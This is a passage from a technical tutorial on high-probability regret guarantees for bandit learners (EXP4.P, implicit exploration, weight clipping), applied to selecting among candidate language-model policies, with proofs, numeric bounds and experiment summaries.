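If a policy's selection probability never falls below 0.5, V is at most 20,000 over 10,000 rounds, so the policy's error is at most about 514 with 99% probability. At a constant selection probability of 0.001, V could be as large as 10 million, and the error bound would be about 11,500, which is more than the number of rounds.

With losses, the harmful error is overestimating the best policy's loss, so both R and V can be large. With rewards, the harmful error is underestimating the best policy's reward. The estimate can be too low by at most 1 per round, so R is 1, but V is as large as with losses.

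V is also unknown in advance, because it depends on the selection probabilities the run produces. Earlier inequalities of this type typically required an upper limit on V, but Beygelzimer and colleagues' version holds for any value of V. Their algorithm, EXP4.P, can therefore track a limit on each policy's variance during the run and add a matching bonus to that policy's estimated reward.

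## EXP4.P: forced exploration and a confidence bonus

A learner that works with rewards can guard against underestimating the best policy by using an upper confidence bound: the estimate plus a margin wide enough that the true value almost certainly lies below the total. Auer and colleagues built such margins into EXP3.P, a version of EXP3 for bandits without experts. In every round, EXP3.P adds a bonus of α/(p_j √(KT)) to the estimated reward of each action j, where p_j is the action's current probability and α sets the size of the margin. Neglected actions therefore get the largest bonuses. EXP3.P also picks an action uniformly at random with probability γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most

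4√(KT ln(KT/δ)) + 4√((5/3) KT ln K) + 8 ln(KT/δ).

*Lecture 13 Scribe Notes*, from a course at the Indian Institute of Science, give the simpler bound 5.15√(KT ln(K/δ)) with a different tuning of the algorithm.

Beygelzimer and colleagues extended the idea to experts. They first show that confidence bounds alone are not enough. Suppose a learner discards experts whose bounds fall too low and picks uniformly among the actions that the remaining experts recommend. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0. In each round, a randomly chosen expert recommends the bad arm and all the rest recommend the good one. Every expert does well, so the learner discards none, yet it picks the bad arm half the time. Following one surviving expert at random avoids this problem, but if only one of more than 2T experts ever earns a reward, the learner will more likely than not never try that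 expert.

### The algorithm

EXP4.P keeps a weight for each policy. Let u_i be policy i's share of the total weight. In EXP4 without forced exploration, u_i is also the selection probability. Each round of EXP4.P has four steps:

1. The learner gives every possible answer at least a minimum probability p_min, by drawing from p(y) = (1 − K p_min) Σ_i u_i π_i(y) + p_min.
2. It shows the answer y that it drew, observes the reward r, and estimates every policy's reward as r̂_i = π_i(y) r/p(y).
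3. It computes v̂_i = Σ_y π_i(y)/p(y) for every policy, where the sum covers all K possible answers. This number is an upper limit on the variance of r̂_i.
4. It multiplies policy i's weight by exp((p_min/2)(r̂_i + v̂_i √(ln(N/δ)/(KT)))).

The floor is p_min = √(ln N/(KT)). It keeps r̂_i below 1/p_min, so one observed reward can multiply a weight by at most e^(1/2), or about 1.65. In step 4, every policy receives a bonus in every round, and the bonus is largest for policies that typically give answers the learner rarely shows.

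If one of the experts always picks an action uniformly at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret of EXP4.P is at most

6√(KT ln(N/δ)).

The bound is below T only if T exceeds 36K ln(N/δ). For the online shop with ten banners and a million rules, this threshold is about 6,600 rounds at δ = 0.01. After a million rounds, the bound is about 0.08 per round.

### Why the bound holds

The first half of the proof shows that the bonus is large enough. In each round, the gap between policy i's true expected reward and r̂_i averages zero and is never above 1. Its second moment is at most Σ_y π_i(y)²/p(y), which is at most v̂_i. Beygelzimer and colleagues apply their martingale inequality to each policy with failure probability δ/N. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's true total reward G_i then satisfies

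G_i ≤ Ĝ_i + √(ln(N/δ)) · (√(KT) + Σ_t v̂_i/√(KT)),

where Ĝ_i is the policy's total estimated reward. The right-hand side is its upper confidence bound, U_i.

The second half shows that the learner earns nearly as much as the largest U_i. The final weight of policy i depends exponentially on U_i, so the usual argument about the total weight applies. Three costs remain:

- Random answers from the floor cost at most K p_min T = √(KT ln N).
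- The bonuses inflate the upper bounds. For any one answer, Σ_i u_i π_i(y)/p(y) is at most 1/(1 − K p_min). Adding this up over all K answers limits the average v̂_i to K/(1 − K p_min).
- The squared estimates add up to at most about K times the uniform expert's estimated reward, which is why the theorem requires that expert.

The last line of the printed proof omits a term, and including it could raise the constant to 7. The proof also rounds a factor of e − 2 ≈ 0.72 up to 1. Keeping the unrounded factor brings the constant back below 6 whenever the bound is less than T.

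*Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing* (2026) still cites this theorem as the high-probability counterpart of EXP4's bound. Xu and Klabjan use the same name for a different algorithm in *Regret Bounds and Reinforcement Learning Exploration of EXP-based Algorithms* (2020), where they describe high-probability regret for bandits with experts as unstudied. Their bound includes a term 4K√(KNT ln(NT/δ)), which grows with the square root of the number of experts. For the shop with a million rules and a million rounds, this term is over 700 million, while the bound by Beygelzimer and colleagues is about 81,000.

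### An experiment with news articles

Beygelzimer and colleagues tested EXP4.P on choosing which news article to highlight on the Yahoo! front page. The reward was 1 if the visitor clicked and 0 otherwise. Their data came from 41 million visits in May 2009 for which Yahoo! had chosen the article uniformly at random, so they could estimate without bias how any algorithm would have performed. There were 253 articles in total, with about 21 to choose from at each visit.

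Users were grouped into five clusters, and each expert assigned one article to each cluster. With 21 articles, this gives 21^5, or about 4 million, experts. The weights factor by cluster, so the program never had to list every expert.

The experiment split visits into a learning group, where the algorithm explored and received feedback, and a deployment group, where it always followed the best policy found so far and learned nothing. The third method, ε-greedy, mostly uses the policy that currently looks best and occasionally explores at random. The table gives click rates relative to random choice.

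| | EXP4.P | EXP4 | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning group | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Deployment group | 1.65 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

EXP4.P explored most and found the best policy, but its own choices while learning were only 5% better than random. The theorem limits regret in the learning group, where EXP4.P came last, but does not cover the deployment group, where EXP4.P had its advantage. Only one figure is reported for each method, so the experiment does not test whether EXP4.P varies less from run to run.

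### What happens with text

The floor on answers fails first, because the probabilities in step 1 are valid only if K p_min is at most 1, which requires T ≥ K ln N. With a uniform expert added to policies A and B, that means about 1.4·10^30 rounds. For 10,000 rounds, the formula gives a K p_min of 1.2·10^13, so the policies' advice would get a negative weight. Lowering the floor to its largest valid value, 1/K, makes every answer a uniformly random string. Lowering it further, so that only 1% of answers are random, reduces the learning rate to about 4·10^−33, and the weights would barely change during the run.

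The uniform expert also writes random strings. In the running example, it starts with a third of the weight and would keep it at such a low learning rate, so over 3,000 of the 10,000 answers would be nonsense. Auer and colleagues note that the set need not contain a uniform expert if some weighted average of the experts is uniform. A and B satisfy this condition for one-token answers, where their average gives each token probability 0.5, but not for longer ones. Real language models never come close to satisfying it, because they almost never write random strings.

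The bonus fails for a different reason: v̂_i depends on the number of answers, K, and not on how much the models disagree. If A and B have equal shares and there is no floor, v̂_i is exactly K, or 1.3·10^30, for both, and it would still be K if A and B were the same model. But the variance of their estimates is below 1, because the second moment of the importance ratio is 1.93.

The resulting bound for A and B is about 1.6·10^18 at δ = 0.01, although regret cannot exceed 10,000.

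### A floor on policies

The learner can force exploration among policies instead of answers. McMahan and Streeter already analysed such a rule, which sometimes follows an expert chosen uniformly at random, but they bounded only its expected regret. With this rule, the selection probabilities are

w_i = (1 − γ) u_i + γ/N, where γ = √(N ln N/T).

The learner draws from the ordinary mixture Q, so every answer comes from one of the candidates. The ceiling on the importance ratio becomes ρ_i ≤ 1/w_i ≤ N/γ. The bonus can use the second moment itself,

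v_i = Σ_y π_i(y)²/Q(y) = 1 + χ²(π_i‖Q),

and the update multiplies policy i's weight by exp((γ/(2N))(ρ_i r + v_i √(ln(N/δ)/(NT)))).

No published theorem appears to cover exactly this combination, but the proof by Beygelzimer and colleagues adapts to it with three changes:

- The second moment of the estimate is at most v_i, so the first half of the proof works without the step that dropped a factor of π_i(y).
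- The average of v_i, weighted by the selection probabilities, is at most N. The average weighted by the shares u_i is therefore at most N/(1 − γ), which replaces K/(1 − K p_min).
- Since w_i ρ_i ≤ 1, the weighted sum of squared estimates, Σ_i u_i (ρ_i r)², is at most Σ_i ρ_i r/(1 − γ). Over the whole run, the sum of ρ_i r is the total of N estimated rewards, none of them above the largest U_i. The uniform expert is no longer necessary.

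Every K in the argument then becomes N. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 6√(NT ln(N/δ)).

For A and B, the bound falls from 1.6·10^18 to about 1,950, or 0.2 per round, with 99% confidence. This is about 12 times the bound of 167 on average regret, but it leaves at most a 1% chance of a regret as large as 3,500. EXP4 reached that regret in about 9% of runs in the example with policies C and D.

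The closest published theorems concern linear bandits, in which each action is a list of d numbers and its reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. *Best of Both Worlds Model Selection* (2022) proves a high-probability bound for an algorithm called Geometric Hedge, whose bonuses average exactly d over the learner's choices. If each language model gets its own coordinate, then d = N and the bonus for model i is proportional to 1/w_i. The theorem assumes that the learner observes an action's exact reward, but a language model's score depends on which answer it samples. *Achieving Near Instance-Optimality and Minimax-Optimality in Stochastic and Adversarial Linear Bandits Simultaneously* (2021) adapts an earlier version of the algorithm to noisy rewards. With one coordinate per model, neither algorithm uses the text of an answer to learn about the other models.

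*Contextual Bandits with Stochastic Experts* (2018) already derives confidence margins for importance-weighted estimates based on chi-squared divergence, when the rewards follow a fixed distribution.

### Computing the bonus

The sum v_i runs over every possible text, so the learner cannot compute it exactly. But v_i is also the average of ρ_i over answers sampled from policy i, so the learner can estimate it without the overseer by generating extra answers and scoring them under all the candidates. This estimate is fairly stable because the ratios never exceed 1/w_i.

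Replacing v_i with its upper limit, 1/w_i, takes less computation. The proof still works because it only requires that each bonus be at most N/γ and their average at most N/(1 − γ), and 1/w_i satisfies both limits. For A and B, the replacement changes little when their selection probabilities are equal. If A's selection probability is at the floor of 0.0059, the upper limit is 170 and the exact value is about 128. For one-token answers, the exact value at that floor is only 1.16, so using the upper limit would lead to far more exploration than necessary.

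With the easily computed bonus, the algorithm is close to EXP3.P with each model treated as an arm, except that it estimates rewards from the text. EXP3.P has a slightly better guarantee. For two models, IISc's bound is about 1,680, compared with 1,950 for EXP4.P. Using the text lowers the variance, but the proof doesn't use this, because the floor has to work even for policies that have nothing in common. If the operator knows that the ratios are always small, as they are for single tokens from A and B, the learner can do without a floor.

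### The price of exploration

A floor on policies reduces reward much less than a floor on answers does, but it still sends some prompts to policies that the learner has good reason to think are worse. The table covers 10,000 rounds, and its third column counts the rounds in which the floor alone selects a policy other than the best one.

| Candidates | Share of rounds explored | Rounds given to other policies | Regret bound at δ = 0.01 |
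|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 59 | 1,950 |
| 6 | 3.3% | 273 | 3,700 |
| 20 | 7.7% | 735 | 7,400 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 8,300 | 64,000 |

With 1,000 candidates, the learner explores most of the time and still has no useful guarantee, because the bound doesn't fall below the number of rounds until the run is more than 400,000 rounds long. In longer runs, the share of rounds spent exploring shrinks, but the number grows. With two candidates, the learner explores in about 118 rounds of a 10,000-round run and about 1,180 rounds of a million-round run.

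The bonus adds exploration beyond the floor. Suppose two policies have no answers in common, and one earns 1 in every round while the other earns 0. The bonus grows as the bad policy's selection probability falls, so that probability settles at about 1.6%, well above the floor of 0.6%. The effect is greater when the difference in reward is smaller. If the policies differ by 0.1 per round, the learner still picks the worse one in about 16% of rounds at the end of a 10,000-round run, compared with about 6% with the floor but no bonus.

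Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that mixing in a uniform choice raises every below-average probability, including those that already meet the minimum, and can double the probability of a bad action. Their alternative raises only the probabilities below the minimum and scales down the others. For text, this would require sorting all K answers, but if the minimum applies to policies, it requires sorting only N numbers.

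Regret counts each of these rounds as a loss of at most 1, so 59 rounds with a bad policy add at most 59 to the regret, which is small compared with a bound of 1,950. This comparison is misleading if the policy sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, because one such answer can do more harm than thousands of dull ones. The floor also stays the same however often the overseer has rejected a policy's answers, so the learner keeps showing new ones at the same minimum rate.

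An operator can remove a dangerous candidate from the set, and regret then compares the learner only with the remaining candidates. The operator can also separate learning from deployment, as in the Yahoo! experiment, and show exploratory answers to paid testers instead of the public. The guarantee then applies to the testers' prompts, which may differ from those of real users.

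## Implicit exploration: a constant in the denominator

Implicit exploration (IX) keeps importance-weighted estimates from becoming too large without forcing the learner to explore. It changes only the arithmetic. If the learner chose an action with probability p and observed a loss ℓ, it records an estimated loss of

ℓ/(p + γ)

instead of ℓ/p, where γ is a small positive constant. It still records zero for every action it did not choose. The estimate can never exceed 1/γ, and the learner draws its actions from the usual exponential weights, with no floor and no bonus.

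*Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations* (Kocák, Neu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the idea for learners that sometimes see the losses of actions they did not take. For example, two news feeds may carry the same article, so a click on one shows how the other would have done. An earlier algorithm explored within a small set of actions that together revealed every loss, and it had to know before each choice which losses each action would reveal. With γ in the denominator, the learner needs this information only after choosing. Kocák and colleagues call their method "merely pretending to explore", because it biases the estimates instead of the choices. They bounded only expected regret, but Neu later proved that the same estimates also give a regret bound that holds with high probability in a single run.

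### Optimistic for losses, pessimistic for rewards

The new estimate averages p/(p + γ) times the true loss, so its average is always too low. The shortfall is larger for actions that the learner chooses less often. For two policies treated as arms over 10,000 rounds, Neu's formula gives γ ≈ 0.0042. The estimate then averages 99.2% of the true loss for a policy chosen with probability 0.5, but only 19% for one chosen with probability 0.001.

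The bias is optimistic because a low estimated loss makes a policy look better than it is. Optimistic bias is safer than pessimistic bias for an online learner. The learner chooses the policy more often, which raises p and shrinks the shortfall.

With rewards, the same constant has the opposite effect. The estimate r/(p + γ) is also too low on average, but a low reward makes a policy look worse, and the estimates for neglected policies are lowered most. EXP3.P and EXP4.P therefore add a bonus to the estimated rewards of neglected choices. Pessimism can still be useful when the learner cannot collect more data. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024) use it in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* to avoid selecting policies that the logged data hardly covers.

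### Why the total is rarely much too high

Neu's proof is only a few lines long. Let ℓ̂ be the unbiased estimate of an action's loss in one round, and let ℓ̃ be the IX estimate of the same loss. Both are zero if the learner chose a different action.

1. Since ℓ is at most 1, ℓ/(p + γ) ≤ ℓ/(p + γℓ). When the learner chooses the action, the right-hand side equals ℓ̂/(1 + γℓ̂).
2. For any z ≥ 0, z/(1 + z/2) ≤ ln(1 + z). Setting z = 2γℓ̂ gives ℓ̃ ≤ ln(1 + 2γℓ̂)/(2γ), or exp(2γℓ̃) ≤ 1 + 2γℓ̂.
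3. The unbiased estimate averages ℓ, so the right-hand side averages 1 + 2γℓ, which is at most exp(2γℓ). Therefore exp(2γ(ℓ̃ − ℓ)) averages at most 1, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
4. Multiplying over all T rounds shows that exp(2γ(L̃ − L)) also averages at most 1, where L̃ and L are the action's total estimated and true losses. By Markov's inequality, L̃ − L exceeds ε with probability at most exp(−2γε).

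Setting this probability to δ/K and adding up over K actions gives the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action satisfies

L̃ − L ≤ ln(K/δ)/(2γ).

The martingale inequality behind EXP4.P requires limits on both the range and the variance of the estimates. The result here requires neither, because a very large ℓ̂ enters the bound on ℓ̃ only through its logarithm. The result is one-sided, so it does not limit how far the total may fall below the true loss.

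For two policies, γ ≈ 0.0042 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 443. In the earlier example with policies C and D, EXP4 overestimated the better policy's total loss by about 3,600 in 9% of runs.

The proof relies only on the inequality at the end of step 2, so it also holds for other estimates that satisfy that inequality. Neu gives two, ℓ/(p + γℓ) and ln(1 + 2γℓ/p)/(2γ). For a loss of 1 and a selection probability of 0.001, the logarithmic estimate is 268 and the IX estimate is 194.

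### Guarantees for single runs

EXP3-IX is EXP3 with IX estimates. Neu recommends γ = η/2 and proves that with η = √(2 ln K/(KT)), the regret of a single run is at most

2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT/ln K) + 1) ln(2/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For two policies over 10,000 rounds at δ = 0.05, this is about 1,220, or 0.12 per round. The proof actually needs only half of the term with √(2KT/ln K), which lowers the bound to about 780. If the learner does not know T in advance, it can let η and γ shrink as the run goes on, and the printed bound becomes about 1,730.

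The choice γ = η/2 also limits how much one round can reduce a policy's weight. No estimate exceeds 1/γ, so η times the estimate is at most 2, and the policy keeps at least a fraction e^−2, or about 0.14, of its weight. A single rejected answer that could take a policy's selection probability from 0.001 to 2.4·10^−7 under EXP4 would take it only to 0.0002 under IX. If the rival policy then had a loss of 1 in every round, the probability would return to 0.001 after about 200 rounds, compared with 1,000 under EXP4.

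The proof still works when each arm is a language model whose loss depends on the answer it samples, because step 3 uses only the average of the unbiased estimate. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (2026) bounds the expected regret for such noisy rewards by 2√(2KT ln K), even if an adversary reacts to the learner's earlier choices. For two policies, this bound is about 333. That is twice EXP4's bound, but EXP4's bound does not cover expected regret against such an adversary. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a high-probability version for noisy losses with γ = η, a setting in which one observation can reduce a policy's weight by at most a factor of e^−1.

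EXP4-IX extends the method to experts. It adds γ to the probability of the chosen action under the whole mixture and then averages over each expert's recommendations as EXP4 does. The bound is the same as for EXP3-IX, except that ln N replaces ln K. Tuning γ to a particular δ gives a bound of the form 2√(2KT ln(N/δ)), with a constant of about 2.8, compared with 6 for EXP4.P. The untuned bound holds for every δ at once, whereas EXP4.P needs δ to calculate its bonus. For the online shop with ten banners and a million rules, the untuned bound after a million rounds is about 0.04 per round at δ = 0.01, half of EXP4.P's.

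### Ten arms and a million rounds

Neu compared EXP3, EXP3.P and EXP3-IX in a simulation with ten actions, T = 10^6 rounds and losses of 0 or 1. Eight actions had an average loss of 0.5 throughout, and a ninth had 0.4. The tenth averaged 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, so its total loss became the lowest only after about 833,000 rounds. Neu ran each algorithm 50 times at each of many learning rates, from 0.01 to 100 times the theoretical rate. EXP3-IX did much better than EXP3.P, and it adapted to the change in the tenth action much more reliably than EXP3.

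The experiment covers a single problem, designed to expose the weakness of EXP3. Fifty runs are enough to show a wide spread in regret, but not to measure rare failures. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 60% chance of not appearing in any of the 50.

Neu also noticed that the IX algorithms still drew every arm roughly √T times, although nothing forced them to. The optimistic bias offers an explanation. Suppose a neglected action has a true loss of a and the leading action a smaller loss of b. The neglected action's recorded loss averages a · p/(p + γ), and the leader's is close to b. The neglected action stops losing ground when the two are equal, which happens at about

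p = γb/(a − b).

In the simulation, γ is about 0.00034. If the leading action has a loss of 0.4, an action with a loss of 0.5 should settle at a probability of around 0.0014. Over a million rounds, it would be drawn about 1,400 times, the same order as √T = 1,000. The calculation ignores random fluctuations and the time the learner takes to settle.

Unlike a floor, this kind of exploration depends on how bad the alternatives are. Suppose there are two policies and γ ≈ 0.0042. If the overseer always rejects one policy's answers and the other policy has a loss of 0.1, the rejected policy would settle at about 0.05% of rounds. The floor in the policy-level version of EXP4.P would give it 0.59%. If the losses were 0.5 and 0.4, the worse policy would settle at about 1.7% of rounds, compared with roughly 16% under EXP4.P with its bonus.

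### Adding the constant to a sequence probability

For text, EXP4-IX as published would calculate policy i's loss as

π_i(y) ℓ/(Q(y) + γ).

With ten banners, γ is small compared with the probability of any banner that the learner shows often. But with texts, the γ that the theorem prescribes is far larger than the probability of any answer. For policies A and B with 100 tokens and 10,000 rounds, γ = ½√(2 ln N/(KT)) is about 5·10^−18. The most likely answer, a hundred ones, has a probability below 10^−22, so the denominator Q(y) + γ is almost equal to γ for every answer.

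If A writes an answer with 60 ones and the overseer rejects it, the ordinary per-policy estimate for A is just under 2, while the EXP4-IX estimate is about 10^−12. Even a rejected answer of a hundred ones would add only 0.000013 to A's estimated loss. After 10,000 such rejections, A's total would be about 0.13, and with the prescribed learning rate of 10^−17 the selection probabilities would not visibly change. Even with a larger learning rate of η = 0.0083, those 10,000 extremely unlikely rejections would change A's weight by only about 0.1%.

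The theorem remains true, but its bound for this case is about 10^18. It is compatible with a learner that never learns.

No single value of γ suits answers of different lengths, even a much smaller one. Suppose γ is 10^−6. A typical ten-token answer from A has a probability of about 0.001, so the learner records nearly all of its loss. A typical hundred-token answer has a probability of about 10^−29, so the learner records almost none. A policy that writes long answers would appear to have almost no losses, and the learner would increasingly choose it however bad its answers were.

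The difficulty lies in treating whole texts as actions, and EXP3-IX can work well with language models when the actions are something else. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) uses it to decide whether a model should answer a question or reply "I don't know". The actions are thresholds for a confidence score, taken from a finite grid. If the model answers, the user's verdict also reveals the loss for every other threshold that would have let the answer through. The algorithm therefore adds γ to the total probability of all the thresholds that allow the answer. This total does not shrink as answers get longer, because the probabilities are assigned to thresholds rather than to texts.

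### Moving the constant to the policies

For the choice among candidate policies, the constant should be small relative to a selection probability, not a sequence probability. The estimate for policy i then becomes

L̃_i = ρ_i ℓ/(1 + γρ_i) = π_i(y) ℓ/(Q(y) + γπ_i(y)).

In the second form, γ is multiplied by π_i(y), so the added term shrinks along with the other probabilities as the answer gets longer. The denominator is the mixture probability of y if policy i's selection weight were larger by γ. If the candidates have no answers in common, the formula reduces to ℓ/(w_i + γ) for the policy that generated the answer, as in EXP3-IX.

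Adding γ ≈ 0.0042 to the denominator lowers the estimate for A's answer with 60 ones from 1.999 to 1.983 when the selection probabilities are equal. When A's selection probability is only 0.001, it lowers the estimate from 769 to 183.

The following derivation adapts Neu's proof and is not a published theorem. The concentration result carries over directly. Replacing ℓ̂ with ρ_i ℓ in steps 1 and 2 gives exp(2γL̃_i) ≤ 1 + 2γρ_i ℓ, and the mean of ρ_i ℓ is policy i's true expected loss. Steps 3 and 4 then apply to N policies instead of K actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, no policy's total estimated loss exceeds its true expected loss by more than ln(N/δ)/(2γ).

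The bias is also easy to bound. The IX estimate falls short of the unbiased one by γρ_i² ℓ/(1 + γρ_i), which is at most γρ_i². On average, the shortfall in one round is therefore at most

γ E[ρ_i²] = γ(1 + χ²(π_i‖Q)).

With equal selection probabilities, this limit is 0.008 for A with 100-token answers. It grows as the learner selects a policy less often, but only if the policy is easy to tell apart from the others. At a selection probability of 0.0059, the limit for A is about 0.53 with 100-token answers and 0.005 with single tokens. It is small with single tokens because the learner can get nearly all the information it needs about A from B's answers.

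### The remaining regret step

The estimates are never negative, so the argument about total weight from the average-regret proof still applies. In every run and for every policy j,

Σ_t Σ_i w_i L̃_i − Σ_t L̃_j ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2) Σ_t Σ_i w_i L̃_i².

To turn this into a bound on regret, let A_t = Σ_i w_i ρ_i L̃_i in round t. Because the products w_i ρ_i sum to one, Σ_i w_i L̃_i equals the observed loss minus γA_t. Because L̃_i is at most ρ_i, the sum of squares Σ_i w_i L̃_i² is at most A_t. With η = 2γ, the two corrections total at most η Σ_t A_t.

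Here the original proof does not carry over. It relies on at most one action having a non-zero estimate in each round, but a single text can give every candidate a non-zero estimate. Neu met the same obstacle with side observations and dealt with it by bounding each action separately, which makes one of the terms in the bound larger. For policies, this extra cost is avoidable. The product w_i ρ_i is the probability that policy i wrote the answer, given its text, so A_t is a weighted average of the estimates. The exponential function is convex, and therefore

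exp(2γA_t) ≤ Σ_i w_i ρ_i exp(2γL̃_i) ≤ 1 + 2γ Σ_i w_i ρ_i².

The right-hand side averages 1 + 2γV_t, where V_t = Σ_i w_i E[ρ_i²] is the same quantity that governs average regret. Markov's inequality then shows, as in step 4, that η Σ_t A_t exceeds η Σ_t V_t by more than ln(2/δ) with probability at most δ/2. Using the other δ/2 for the concentration result, and writing v for an upper limit on V_t, gives

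regret ≤ (2 ln N + ln(2/δ))/η + ηvT + ln(2/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The best η for a given δ makes this 2√(vT ln(2N²/δ)) + ln(2/δ).

The limit v = N is always valid, whatever the length of the answers. A smaller limit is 1 + C, where C is the chi-squared capacity that Eldowa and colleagues use for expected regret. For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the table compares the resulting bounds with those for the policy-level version of EXP4.P.

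| Candidates | v | EXP4.P on policies | IX on policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1,950 | 740 |
| 6 | 6 | 3,700 | 1,470 |
| 20 | 20 | 7,400 | 3,010 |
| 1,000 unrelated | 1,000 | 64,000 | 27,700 |
| 1,000 in ten families of near-copies | 10 | 64,000 | 2,770 |

For 1,000 unrelated candidates, neither bound is below the number of rounds. For ten families of near-copies, IX limits the regret of a single run to 0.28 per round, while EXP4.P's bound does not improve with the similarity.

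However similar the candidates are, v is at least 1. For identical policies, the bound on average regret can shrink to zero, but a bound on the regret of a single run generally cannot, because the learner may sample unusually bad answers. If each answer's loss is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the total loss over 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of 50, even with only one policy.

IX needs only the scoring passes that EXP4 needs, without the extra sampled answers that EXP4.P uses to estimate its bonus. The operator must fix γ and η, or a schedule for them, before the run, because the proof does not allow them to depend on what the learner observes. Neu left high-probability bounds for adaptive tuning as an open problem. If the guess for v is poor, the inequality still holds with the true values of V_t in place of v, because it holds for any fixed η. With two unrelated policies, setting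 η to twice its best value would raise the main part of the bound by a quarter, from about 730 to 910.

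## Clipping and other ways of shrinking large weights

Implicit exploration shrinks all importance ratios, small ones a little and large ones a lot. Clipping is a cruder method that leaves ratios up to a cap M unchanged and replaces larger ones with M, so policy i's estimated loss becomes min(ρ_i, M) · ℓ. Operators use clipping mostly for logged answers, where nothing else limits the ratio.

### What a cap removes

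Let μ be the policy that wrote the answers, which may be the learner's own mixture. When ρ_i exceeds M, the clipped estimate falls short of the unbiased one by (ρ_i − M)ℓ. Averaging over answers from μ, and using μ(y)ρ_i(y) = π_i(y), gives

bias = −Σ π_i(y) (1 − M/ρ_i(y)) ℓ(y), summed over the texts with ρ_i(y) > M.

*Double Clipping* (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues, 2023) proves the same formula for rewards. The bias is the candidate's loss-weighted probability of texts above the cap, with each text also weighted by the fraction of its ratio that the cap removes. This bias is never positive.

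A simple bound follows from (ρ − 2M)² ≥ 0, which rearranges to ρ − M ≤ ρ²/(4M). The size of the bias is therefore at most

E[ρ_i²]/(4M) = (1 + χ²(π_i‖μ))/(4M).

Since min(ρ, M)² is at most Mρ, the clipped ratio has a second moment of at most M, and also at most 1 + χ². With n answers, the variance of the average is at most the smaller of these two bounds divided by n. Raising M reduces the bias but allows more variance.

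When policy B writes all the answers and each is ten tokens long, the second moment of policy A's ratio is 4.67. A cap of 20 can remove at most 0.058 of A's loss, and it removes exactly 0.013 if every answer has a loss of 1. For 100-token answers, the second moment is five million, and the same bound with a cap of M = 100 is about 12,400, too large to be useful. The table gives exact values for the 100-token case, with 10,000 answers from B and a true loss of 1 for A.

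| Cap M | Average estimate | Standard error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 100,000 | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| none | 1 | 22 | 22 |

A cap of M = 100 removes 73% of A's loss. It affects every answer with 56 or more ones, and A writes such an answer 82% of the time. A cap keeps most of the loss only if it exceeds the ratio of the candidate's typical answers, which is about exp(KL), or 3,300 here.

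The best cap is around 4,000, and it still leaves an error of 0.48. With a million answers, the best cap rises to about 120,000 and the error falls to 0.18. *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data* (2019) similarly concludes that the threshold should grow with the sample size, for a variant that discards large weights instead of capping them. But an operator can't calculate the best cap from the log, because the bias depends on the losses of answers that the log hardly contains.

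Lichtenberg and colleagues try to offset the bias by also raising small ratios to a floor of 1/L. This lowered the error in their simulation with eight actions and 300 rounds. For A and B with a cap of 100 and a floor of 0.01, the floor restores only 0.007 of the missing 0.73.

### Caps on the learner's own answers

When the learner draws from its own mixture, no ratio exceeds 1/w_i, where w_i is policy i's selection probability, so a cap of 100 changes nothing until a policy's selection probability falls below 0.01. Below that, the bias can become large. If A's selection probability is 0.001, the cap removes about 65% of A's loss with 100-token answers.

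For a learner that works with losses, this bias corrects itself, as it does with implicit exploration, and disappears once w_i is back above 1/M. Nothing corrects it when the answers come from a log, and the candidate that differs most from μ tends to look best, so an operator with a log should clip rewards instead. The error is then pessimistic, which can lead the operator to reject a better candidate. For example, if A always earns 1 and B always earns 0.3, a cap of 100 gives A an estimated reward of 0.27, and the operator keeps B.

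A hard cap also needs a different proof from the one used for implicit exploration. Neu's argument requires an estimate x that satisfies exp(λx) ≤ 1 + λρℓ for some λ > 0. When ρ is below the cap, the capped estimate equals ρℓ, so the inequality fails whenever ρℓ is positive, because exp(u) > 1 + u for every u > 0.

The failure reflects a real difference between the cap and implicit exploration. Suppose a policy shares no answers with the others, always has a loss of 1, and has a selection probability of 1/M = 0.01. The cap leaves its weights unchanged, and over 10,000 rounds its total estimated loss has a standard deviation of about 1,000. Implicit exploration with γ = 0.01 would halve every estimate, which lowers the estimated total by about 5,000 and makes it practically impossible to overestimate the true total.

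A bound for the hard cap has to control the variance. Bernstein's inequality can be used when the answers are independent, and a martingale inequality such as Freedman's can be used when the learner adapts. For two policies, 10,000 rounds, M = 100 and δ = 0.05, the martingale inequality of Beygelzimer and colleagues limits the overestimate to about 3,300 if selection probabilities can fall to 0.01 or below. The limit for implicit exploration with γ = 0.01 is 184.

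Sakhi and colleagues found a neater way to handle the variance. In terms of rewards, let z = min(ρr, 1/λ). Because u − u²/2 ≤ ln(1 + u) for u ≥ 0, Neu's argument works for z − λz²/2, the clipped value minus a penalty for its square. With probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate's true average reward is at least

(1/n) Σ (z − λz²/2) − ln(1/δ)/(λn).

The expression u − u²/2 peaks at u = 1, so a cap of 1/λ makes this guarantee strongest. The derivation also shows that the cap should apply to the product ρr rather than the ratio alone, although both give the same result when rewards are 0 or 1. With λ of order 1/√n, the bound is tighter than the empirical Bernstein bound that other researchers had derived specifically for clipping.

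### Clipping tokens instead of answers

Most reinforcement learning systems for language models clip each token's ratio. The standard algorithm, PPO, drops a token's contribution once its ratio has moved too far from 1. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the usual limit as 0.1 to 0.2 on either side of 1.

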